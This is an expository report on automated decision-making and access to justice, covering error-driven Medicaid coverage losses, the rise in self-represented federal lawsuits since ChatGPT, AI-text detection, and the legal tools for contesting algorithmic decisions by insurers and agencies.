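Nebraska started enforcing the Medicaid work rules in May, eight months early. Wernau, Levi and Gorenstein (2026), in *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules*, reported that roughly 200 people would lose coverage on August 1. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes a cancer patient who was told by the state that he had lost his coverage. Nebraska was not among the six states planning to use AI, so its experience mostly shows how the paperwork can fail people even when AI isn't involved. Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reports that the federal government has since let states wait until July 2027 to start ending coverage. States must decide by December 11 whether to wait.

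### From a small error rate to many wrongful decisions

The main group that these checks cover has about 20 million people. States must check them at least every six months, which comes to roughly 40 million checks a year. If states wrongly found that someone had not complied in 1% of those checks, they would send 400,000 mistaken notices. If half of the recipients sorted out the problem within 30 days, the other 200,000 would lose coverage.

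The appeal rate for these decisions is not yet known. The table instead uses the 2024 rates for Medicare Advantage, where patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials and won 80.7% of those appeals.

| Share of checks that are wrong | Mistaken notices a year | Coverage wrongly ended | Corrected on appeal | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1,900 | 18,100 |
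| **1%** | 400,000 | 200,000 | 18,600 | 181,400 |
| **5%** | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 92,800 | 907,200 |

The borrowed appeal rate may be too high. A doctor often has a financial reason to help a Medicare Advantage patient appeal, while a healthy person who loses Medicaid may not find out until she needs care. Patients appeal 0.3% of denied HealthCare.gov claims and win about a third of those appeals. At those rates, appeals would correct only about 200 of the 200,000 mistakes. But people can reapply at any time, so many would get their coverage back without an appeal, though perhaps after missing treatment.

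Lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 20,000 wrongful losses of coverage a year, slightly more than appeals would correct at the Medicare Advantage rates. If help with answering the first notice meant that 60% of recipients cleared up the mistake within 30 days instead of half, another 40,000 would keep their coverage. A chatbot that explained the notice and listed the documents to send might achieve some of that, even if it never drafted an appeal.

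### What claimants and legal-aid groups use

Claimants can use the same consumer chatbots as patients, but there is little evidence on how much these help in benefits cases. Legal-aid groups have begun to use language models to summarize records, translate letters and draft documents. In a field study that Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim published in 2024, legal-aid workers tried such tools, and about nine in ten said the tools made them more productive. That is encouraging for offices that turn clients away, but it reflects the workers' own impressions of their output and doesn't show whether more clients kept their benefits.

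Better evidence exists on human help, and it should lower expectations of how much help improves outcomes. In a study published in 2012, D. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak randomly chose which of 207 people seeking help with unemployment appeals in Massachusetts would be offered representation by Harvard law students. The offer had no statistically significant effect on the chance of winning, and it delayed the decision. Some people who got no offer found help elsewhere, which would hide part of any benefit from representation. The officials who run these hearings also question witnesses themselves, so claimants may need less help than they would in court.

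All of those people had already decided to seek help. AI may do more for claimants who would otherwise ignore a notice.

Legal-aid groups may gain more from AI by using it across many cases. Lawyers in Michigan and Arkansas discovered the failures because several of their clients had the same problem. A language model could help a legal-aid office compare thousands of notices and find, for example, that a state keeps rejecting pay stubs from one payroll company. The office would still need the state's records to find the cause. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which Legal Aid of Arkansas helped create, publishes guides on how to demand those records and challenge the software.

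## Measuring whether AI help changes results in court

US federal courts record whether each party in a civil case had a lawyer and how the case ended. Two 2026 studies use these records to compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Both found many more people suing without a lawyer, and neither found them winning more often.

### What the two studies found

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of filings until 2022 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs. It was greatest in case types where self-representation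 was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and slight in fields such as patents.

They also counted docket entries, which record everything filed or ordered in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases had 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Much of that increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. These entries include judges' orders and opponents' filings. Cases with lawyers also had 23% more entries each, so both sides are probably writing more, as Curl and colleagues predicted.

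The estimate that 18% of complaints in early 2026 contained AI text rests on only 36 flagged complaints out of 200, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers, so 18% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI.

*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, covers about 2.8 million filings and counts only self-represented plaintiffs. Their share rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT to 16.94% after it, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Cohen-Sasson then scored these plaintiffs' complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. A complaint scored high if it had sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and many words that chatbots overuse.

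The main comparison covers complaints that people wrote without a court form. Complaints flagged for high scores cited more law than the others but did worse. Among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Nearly 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others.

### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy say explicitly that they aren't claiming a causal effect. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so they had no comparison group without AI.

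In its response to their study, Georgetown Law proposes other causes. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. Federal agencies also cut back enforcement in 2025, which may have left people to bring their own cases. Self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, before chatbots could have caused the increase.

These alternatives are reasonable, but some data count against them. If more people were being sued over debts, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but in federal court it fell from an average of 4,650 cases a year to 3,896. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, also fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, according to *The New Pro Se*. The enforcement cuts fit the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4%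 to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) comes closest to a causal test. Zhang, Esposito and Yang, who work for micro1, a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. By fiscal 2025, the self-represented share had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend.

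Comparing prisoners with people outside prison is useful because prisoners file in the same courts but usually have little access to chatbots. The comparison rules out explanations that would affect both groups equally, such as a court becoming more welcoming to people without lawyers. It doesn't rule out economic explanations such as consumer debt, or weaker enforcement, because these also affect people outside prison more. Most prisoners also already represented themselves, so the share who did had little room to rise.

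Self-represented filings in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. In nearly all the new cases, applicants asked a judge to make the immigration agency decide a delayed application. According to Shah and Levy, online groups of applicants began sharing instructions in 2023 for drafting such a lawsuit with AI and filing it in Vermont. In a guide posted on Reddit in December 2024, the writer describes using Microsoft Copilot for the draft and paying a lawyer $150 to check it. The instructions may have mattered as much as the AI, because applicants learned from them that they could sue and where to do it.

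In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Shah defended the AI explanation by pointing out that pro se filings rose when powerful models arrived. Cohen-Sasson said it "has to be something to do with the emergence of AI." Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts replied that nobody has shown whether AI is leading people to bring lawsuits they otherwise wouldn't have. AI probably explains a good part of the increase, given its timing and the kinds of case involved, but none of these studies can show how much.

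### Can the detectors be trusted?

Georgetown Law also objects that Pangram, the detector Shah and Levy used, was benchmarked on other kinds of writing. Detectors can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI and miss paraphrased AI text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings.

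However, Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. This is a fair test of false alarms on legal writing and suggests they are rare. The detector could still miss a lot of AI text, so 18% is more likely to be too low than too high. Georgetown Law also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints in the sample as coming from self-represented litigants.

The flag in *The New Pro Se* is less reliable for judging a single complaint, because some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored high. The flagged group therefore includes some complaints written without AI, and the unflagged group probably includes many whose writers used AI in less visible ways. These errors make any difference between the two groups harder to detect.

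### Stronger drafting or weaker claims

The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. If AI makes suing easier, people with weaker claims or less experience may now file when they would previously have given up.

Zhang and colleagues model this choice. Someone with a legal claim can do nothing, hire a lawyer or sue alone. The last two are worth:

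lawyer: (chance of winning with a lawyer × value of the claim) − lawyer's fee

alone: (chance of winning alone × value of the claim) − cost of drafting

Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 and wins half the time, while a person suing alone wins 20% of the time and spends $2,000 worth of effort on drafting. Claims below $10,000 are not worth pursuing, and hiring a lawyer is the better choice above that amount. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $500 without changing the chance of winning, suing alone becomes the best choice for claims between $2,500 and $15,000.

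People with claims between $2,500 and $10,000 go from no chance of winning to a 20% chance. People with claims between $10,000 and $15,000 give up a lawyer, which saves them the fee but lowers their chance of winning from 50% to 20%. AI can therefore raise one group's win rate and lower another's, even if it never gives bad advice.

In federal court, people who would not otherwise have sued seem to outnumber those who gave up lawyers to represent themselves. After ChatGPT's release, average quarterly filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 1,017, while filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 2,271. Even if all 1,017 had instead been filed without a lawyer, they would account for less than half of the increase. But more people may have given up lawyers than this drop shows, because new clients may have replaced some of them.

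AI may help people who can't find a lawyer and still get worse results than a lawyer would, so its measured effect depends on which alternative it is compared with. Two cases in Law360 Pulse illustrate this. Nan Zhong, a Google engineering manager, couldn't find a lawyer after approaching about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, so he used AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Without AI, he might have had no case. James Tyminski, an Ohio defense lawyer, describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, probably with AI, before the court threw out her case. He thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

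### Are more people winning?

As with insurance appeals, the number of people who win can rise even if the win rate doesn't. Average quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 to 6,423, according to *The New Pro Se*. If the same share of filers still won, about 55% more people would win.

The study's own win rates can't show whether that condition holds. They compare flagged and unflagged complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, not plaintiffs' results before and after it. They also cover only cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, which leaves out settlements and most dismissals. In those cases, plaintiffs won 3 of 47 judgments on flagged complaints (6.4%) and 28 of 333 on unflagged ones (8.4%). One more win on a flagged complaint would have raised that group's rate to 8.5%, slightly above the unflagged rate.

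Shah and Levy do compare the two periods, using cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

| How self-represented cases ended | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge dismissed the case** | About 60% | 63% |
| **Parties settled** | About 20% | 23% |
| **Self-represented party lost** | 19% | 13% |
| **Self-represented party won** | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The number of these cases roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. If the win rate had stayed the same, the number of wins would have doubled too. But "under 1%" is too imprecise to show whether it did. A fall in the win rate from 0.9% to 0.5% would have left the number of wins almost unchanged, at about 20 a quarter.

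Settlements are better evidence that more plaintiffs are getting something. They rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, faster than the number of cases grew. But the records don't show what the plaintiffs received, and a company may pay a small sum to end a weak case. Dismissals also rose, from about 1,200 to more than 2,500.

Georgetown Law cites the higher settlement share and lower loss share as possible signs that self-represented people are doing better, but it leaves out the rise in dismissals. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79% to 76%, a small improvement that a change in the mix of cases could explain.

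The data therefore support the 55% estimate for settlements in short cases, but not for court judgments. Many of the recent cases are still open, and cases that go to trial usually take much longer than 180 days. Some successes may also never be recorded as wins, such as when an immigrant sues over a delayed application and drops the case once the agency decides the application.

### Companies' AI and the cost of defending cases

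Lawyers for institutions use AI too, but Zhang and colleagues found that firms with lower revenue per lawyer reported making it a larger part of their work. Some corporate clients restrict its use on their cases because they worry about errors or confidentiality. In an October 2026 test, the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of a set of demanding legal tasks. A company's lawyers can correct and finish the rest, but a self-represented litigant may not notice what is wrong.

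AI has not made top lawyers cheaper either. The largest US law firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025 while their billable hours stayed almost flat. A company that can afford these firms still has the advantage of their lawyers as well as better software.

In Strom (2026), *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, Kristin White, who defends employers, estimates that AI-drafted cases cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. She says the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight more over evidence. Another defense lawyer received replies to her filings within an hour. These are defense lawyers' impressions, not measurements. If they are right, the added cost may also give companies a reason to settle, which would help explain the rise in settlements.

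Institutions that face the same arguments in many cases can reuse their responses. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that mortgage companies' lawyers are seeing fabricated citations and long-debunked arguments throughout a wave of recent suits. Two law firm attorneys writing for Bloomberg Government recommend standard response templates and strategies for rapid dismissal. Reusing responses is a typical advantage of Galanter's repeat players, and AI makes it easier.

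### How courts are responding

More filings have not yet noticeably slowed the federal courts. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases take about as long to finish as they did before the pandemic. But judges and their staff have more documents to read in each case, and only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. National guidance also bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions.

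According to Shah and Levy, most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing. This takes a lawyer a few minutes. A similar rule would be riskier for self-represented people, who may not know it exists, and a judge might read their filings less sympathetically after learning that AI drafted them. Disclosure also doesn't stop errors. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers keep citing invented cases despite courts' orders on AI. Requiring everyone to check their citations would address that problem directly, although checking is easier for someone with a paid legal database.

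Sanctions apply only after a person has done something wrong, so they don't affect careful users. Strom reports that by March 2026, courts had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants over their use of AI, more than half of them since December. The largest award, over $66,000, was against a man suing over rights to single-character internet domain names, who kept filing invented citations even after apologizing for them. A fine that a law firm could easily afford might ruin an individual, so courts should consider a litigant's means as well as the offense. Lawyers, however, can also lose their licenses.

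Courts can also limit filings by capping their length or by requiring a particular person to get permission before filing again. Length limits apply to both sides but are harder on people who can't tell which facts matter legally. A chatbot can shorten a draft, though it may cut something important. Requiring one abusive litigant to get permission affects far fewer people. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of rulings on AI errors, told Strom that many of the self-represented people in it are "vexatious litigants," people who repeatedly bring baseless cases. For them, restricting filings makes more sense than banning AI.

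Rules aimed only at people without lawyers would miss much of the problem. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments." *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports at least 1,000 incidents in which lawyers filed fabricated citations.

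### Debt and eviction cases in state courts

State and local courts handle more than 90% of US civil cases, including most debt and eviction cases. In those courts, the person without a lawyer is usually the defendant. Nearly all the growth in the federal studies was among plaintiffs, so those studies offer little evidence about defendants without lawyers.

Stanford HAI describes one of the first attempts to measure AI use in state trial courts. Because ordinary detectors did poorly on legal text, the researchers adjusted theirs using filings in which judges had found invented citations. They estimate that more than a third of the complaints they examined from 2026 in Santa Clara County, California, were drafted with AI help, up from almost none in 2022. San Francisco had a similar share, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Both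 figures exclude debt collection cases and cover only complaints, which plaintiffs file, so they don't show whether people being sued use AI to respond.

AI could easily make things worse for defendants in debt collection cases. Georgetown Law points out that a handful of companies file most debt collection lawsuits and that corporate filers have begun using AI. If drafting becomes cheaper, a collector can afford to sue over smaller debts. Many of these cases end in a default judgment, which the court grants because the defendant never responded. A chatbot could explain the summons and draft an answer, but only for someone who receives the summons and acts on it in time.

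A study published in 2013 suggests that help with paperwork may not be enough for tenants facing eviction. D. James Greiner, Cassandra Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy randomly offered some Massachusetts tenants a lawyer for the whole case, while the others got more limited help, such as instruction in filling out court forms. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A chatbot can do more than teach tenants to fill out forms, but it can't negotiate with the landlord's lawyer in the courthouse hallway. A related study in another Massachusetts court found no clear benefit from full representation, so the value of a lawyer may depend on how much the court itself helps tenants.

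Courts could also use AI to protect defendants who never respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and reduced the amount in 10%, and 32% had errors that the collector should have corrected first. If the 4% rate were typical, courts should have refused about 40,000 of every million default judgments, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on about eight cases.

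The researchers then tested an AI assistant that helps reviewers check the collector's documents and cites the relevant passages. It reduced errors by up to 62% and review time by up to 34% on the requirements that took the most searching. A court that used it could catch a collector's mistake even if the defendant never responded to the lawsuit.

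## Judging whether a decision can be contested

Contestability is the extent to which a person affected by a decision can find out the reasons for it, challenge those reasons to someone who can change the decision, and get it corrected. Better AI helps with only part of this. A patient can have an excellent chatbot and still lose her appeal because the insurer withheld the record that mattered, or because the reviewer had no time to read her letter.

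The table lists seven things to check, roughly in the order a person needs them.

| What the person needs | How failure shows | What a chatbot can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice that the institution used software** | The letter credits "our clinical team" and mentions no score or forecast. | Draft a question to the institution. It can't detect the software from the letter. |
| **Specific reasons** | The same wording would fit any patient or claimant. | Explain the reasons given and point out what is missing. It can only guess at the rest. |
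| **The records relied on** | The person gets the result without the file, or the file lacks the data that staff entered. | Request the file and find mistakes in it. It can't supply a record the institution withholds. |
| **A way to test the tool** | The institution describes the tool in general terms and calls the details a trade secret. | Redo a simple calculation. It can't reproduce a model it has never seen. |
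| **A reviewer with the power and time to change the result** | Answers come back within minutes and almost always confirm the software's result. | Put the strongest evidence at the top of the letter. It can't make anyone read it. |
| **A decision before harm occurs** | The care or the money stops before anyone hears the appeal. | Save days of drafting. It can't shorten the institution's own delay. |
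| **Correction for others treated alike** | The institution pays the person who complained and keeps the rule. | Compare many people's letters, if somebody has collected them. |

A single failure can defeat a challenge. Michigan's notices did not identify the statement the agency thought was false, Arkansas gave people no way to redo the calculation, and Australians who won their cases could not get the method changed for anyone else.

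### Contesting a decision or changing to satisfy it

When asked for transparency, institutions often explain how the software reached its result. How useful that explanation is depends on what the person wants it for. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking "recourse." A person seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change about herself, such as paying off a debt before she reapplies for a loan. A person contesting a decision thinks it is wrong and wants evidence that would overturn it. Recourse would make no sense for a nursing-home patient, who could qualify for more days only by getting sicker.

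The paper defines a wrong decision mathematically, using loans as its main example. Applied to nursing care, let *y* = 1 if the patient really needs to stay and 0 if she doesn't. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with her characteristics, *x*, needs to stay. The insurer is willing to pay when this probability is above some threshold, *t*. But it doesn't know the true probability. It has a model's estimate, *m*, and a record of her characteristics, *r*, which may contain mistakes. So it actually pays when:

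*m*(*r*) > *t*

The true facts and probabilities would justify paying when *p*(*x*) > *t*. The decision is "epistemically contestable" if it differs from this rule, and "normatively contestable" if it differs from *y*, the patient's real need.

Suppose an insurer stops paying for a patient's stay when a model's estimate of the probability that she needs it is below 50%. Her record omits a wound, the estimate is 40%, and the insurer stops paying. If 70% of patients with such a wound need to stay, the decision is epistemically contestable. If instead the record is complete and the true probability is 40%, the insurer has applied its own standard correctly, but she may be one of the 40 in 100 patients who need the care. If she is, the decision is normatively contestable.

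Freiesleben and colleagues then examine three common ways of explaining a model's result. A counterfactual explanation describes the most similar case that would have had the opposite result. LIME estimates which characteristics pushed the result up or down in similar cases. Anchors looks for a set of conditions that almost always leads to the same result in similar cases. People can object when any of these explanations conflicts with common sense.

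The paper proves that even if the common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near this person's case. Suppose the software ends coverage for a patient who can walk 50 feet and extends it for an otherwise identical patient who can walk 49 feet. One foot shouldn't matter, so one of the two decisions is probably wrong, but the mistake may be extending the second patient's coverage rather than ending the first's.

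Three other kinds of evidence are much better grounds for a reversal:

- *Incorrect data*: the record contains a mistake, and correcting it would change the result. To show this, the person needs to see her data and to try the corrected version in the model.
- *Neglected evidence*: the model never considered a relevant fact, such as the stairs to a patient's front door. Someone has to be willing to look at it.
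- *Conflicting models*: developers could usually have trained many other models that were just as well justified, and some of them would have decided differently. If 35 of 100 such models would approve a request and 65 would deny it, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this person, whichever answer is right.

This account assumes that the institution wants to apply its own standards correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who should supply the evidence in those cases. An insurer that saves money on a mistaken denial has little reason to train another 99 models to expose the mistake, so a regulator or court would probably have to order it to.

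### Notice and reasons

In the United States, the right to reasons for a decision about public benefits comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not cut off people's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing. They were entitled to a notice detailing the reasons, a chance to present their case in person and question witnesses, and an impartial decision maker who relied only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. The ruling doesn't require an agency to disclose its software, but a notice that gives only a new number of home-care hours hardly details the reasons. Due process binds government agencies but generally not private companies.

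Private health plans have similar duties under federal regulations. A denial must give the specific reasons and the plan terms behind them, and the plan must provide any internal guideline it relied on, at least on request. Many of these rules come from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs benefits from private employers and requires a "full and fair" review. According to KFF, federal regulators have not yet explained what that phrase means when the plan uses AI.

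Few US laws require insurers to tell patients that they used AI. Alabama has required disclosure since October 2026, and Utah will require it from January 2027. A broader Colorado law covers important decisions about consumers that software "materially influences." It will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Under the Colorado law, businesses must notify consumers beforehand and explain an unfavorable result within 30 days (Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026).

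The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

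The court also suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. It could help the customer get a contract next time, but by Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning, it would seldom prove that the refusal was wrong.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to listed high-risk uses, even if a person made the final decision. The list includes public benefits, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but doesn't clearly include an insurer's refusal to pay a claim.

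It is less clear when people can start using this right. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, the act's general starting date. *Digital Omnibus AI* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) explains that this date did not change when the EU postponed many of the act's rules on high-risk systems in July. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right appears to be in force already. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections and apply to these uses only from December 2, 2027, so an institution could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until then. People can request an explanation now but may have trouble enforcing the request before that date.

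### The records relied on

A patient with private insurance can request a free copy of her claim file. Under the ERISA regulations, the file includes everything the plan considered or generated while deciding, whether or not the plan relied on it. That seems to include a forecast or risk score about the patient, or an AI summary of her records. The regulations predate these tools, and they are much less certain to give her access to the model itself.

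In Medicaid, claimants can examine their case file before a hearing. A Medicare Advantage patient who files a fast appeal can ask for a copy of what the plan sent to the outside reviewer. The copy is useful only if it arrives in time, and the review may take just a few days.

Requests work better when they specify what the person wants. A patient could ask for the data staff entered about her, every score or forecast the software produced, the guideline applied, and the reviewer's notes. A chatbot can write this request in a minute. It may be even more useful once the file arrives, because it can compare hundreds of pages with the stated reason for the decision and list any contradictions.

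Finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the Colorado law lets consumers ask to correct inaccurate personal data behind an unfavorable decision. They can also ask the business to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable," a phrase businesses could use to refuse.

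### Testing the tool

Even with a complete file, a person may not be able to tell whether the software itself is faulty. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, identify seven things that the company behind a system usually has and its opponent lacks:

- *The model*, which an opponent would need to try different inputs.
- *The data* used to train and evaluate it.
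- *Documentation* of how the designers built it and why.
- *Logs* of how it behaved in actual use.
- *Expertise* to know what to ask for and to challenge technical claims.
- *Computing power* to run tests or train a comparable model.
- *Infrastructure*, the software tools that make such tests practical.

A person contesting a decision can get some expertise from a chatbot and rent computing power from a cloud company. But the institution or its vendor keeps the model, data, documentation and logs unless someone forces it to hand them over.

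Courts often don't order disclosure of the evidence someone needs to contest a decision. The person has to show that they need access, but they may not be able to show it without the evidence they are asking for. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof." They examined 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence in criminal cases, and found that courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

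One of the exceptions was a New Jersey case, *State v. Pickett* (2021). The prosecution relied on seven published studies of TrueAllele's accuracy, but the program's developer had written six of them. The defense could also point to a similar program called FST. A court had ordered the release of FST's code in an earlier case, and experts found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The defense in *Pickett* therefore had good evidence of what a code review might find, but only because an earlier defendant had won access to FST's code.

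Due process does not guarantee people a chance to test the tool used to decide about them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a risk score from a commercial program with a secret method when sentencing a man. The court held that he could adequately contest the score by checking the answers and criminal record that went into it. That would help him find incorrect data, but not show whether the program weighed correct data badly.

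Cen and colleagues suggest that courts should treat different kinds of access as partly interchangeable. If a company won't release its code, it could let the opponent's expert run test cases under supervision, or provide its internal test results and a sample of its logs. Their proposed test for judges draws on existing rules about relevance, proportionality and reasonable alternatives. The order in the UnitedHealth lawsuit resembles this compromise, since it denies access to nH Predict's code but requires the company to disclose its internal analyses. In Europe, under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

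Some tests need surprisingly little access. In many US discrimination cases, the person suing has to show that the institution could have used a less discriminatory method that worked about as well. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that could help them do this without building a rival large AI model. It estimates from as few as seven small models whether a fairer large one exists. The method requires some of the institution's data and an estimate of its model's size, and so far the researchers have tested it only on artificial data. It detects only discrimination between groups, so it wouldn't help a patient whose forecast was wrong for some other reason.

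### Whether human reviewers change results

Many rules on automated decisions rely heavily on human review. Under Medicare Advantage rules, an insurer can't decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial for lack of medical necessity. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen also require a human to sign off on the AI's decision. PYMNTS reports that he added that many don't specify how thorough the review has to be.

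The evidence on whether such reviewers change results is mixed. Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could override it but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Critics attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of supervisors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect.

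*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, gives more encouraging evidence from child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault gave the staff some wrong risk scores when they were deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had other information about each family, and access to such information may be the main condition for useful review. A doctor who reads the patient's full record can notice a bad forecast, but an AI summary alone would give them little to compare it with.

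In Medicare's WISeR trial, physicians in Texas approved more than half of the requests that contractors had not initially approved, so a second look can change many results. But the number of changes doesn't show how good the review is. Suppose software wrongly recommends denial in 50 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers reverse 50 recommendations. They might have caught every mistake, or only two or three if they picked the 50 at random.

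The better measure is the share of known mistakes that reviewers catch. An insurer or regulator could slip files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewers' normal work, or have independent clinicians recheck a random sample. Reviewers who catch only five of 50 planted mistakes are mostly signing off on recommendations without checking them.

Outsiders can look for cruder signs, such as how many decisions each reviewer signs. A doctor who signs 240 denials in an eight-hour day spends an average of two minutes on each, while one who spends 20 minutes on each file can finish only 24. It is also a bad sign if reviewers see the software's answer before they read the file, have to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing, or risk discipline for departing from a forecast. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege the last of these, and the company denies it.

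Human involvement can make a decision harder to contest. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant challenged a refusal by an immigration officer who used Chinook, software that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and offers standard reasons for refusal. The government called Chinook an organizational tool and had been deleting the spreadsheets daily. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted that the officer had made the decision freely and did not order the release of the officer's working notes.

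The GDPR creates a similar temptation. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Where it allows them, people can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An institution might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European regulators' guidance rejects this and says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

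The Court of Justice made such avoidance harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a forecast of nursing-home days could count as the decision if an insurer's staff nearly always followed it.

### State laws on insurers' AI

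Nine states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, according to the lists in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026). Two of the laws concern "downcoding," which is paying a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service.

| State | In force | Main requirements |
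|---|---|---|
| **Maryland** | June 1, 2026 | Insurers report every quarter how many denials they issued and whether they used AI. |
| **Washington** | June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers report how many denials involved AI. |
| **Indiana** | July 1, 2026 | Insurers can't downcode a claim on AI alone, without a professional reading the record. |
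| **Iowa** | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the initial review but can't be the sole basis for a denial. |
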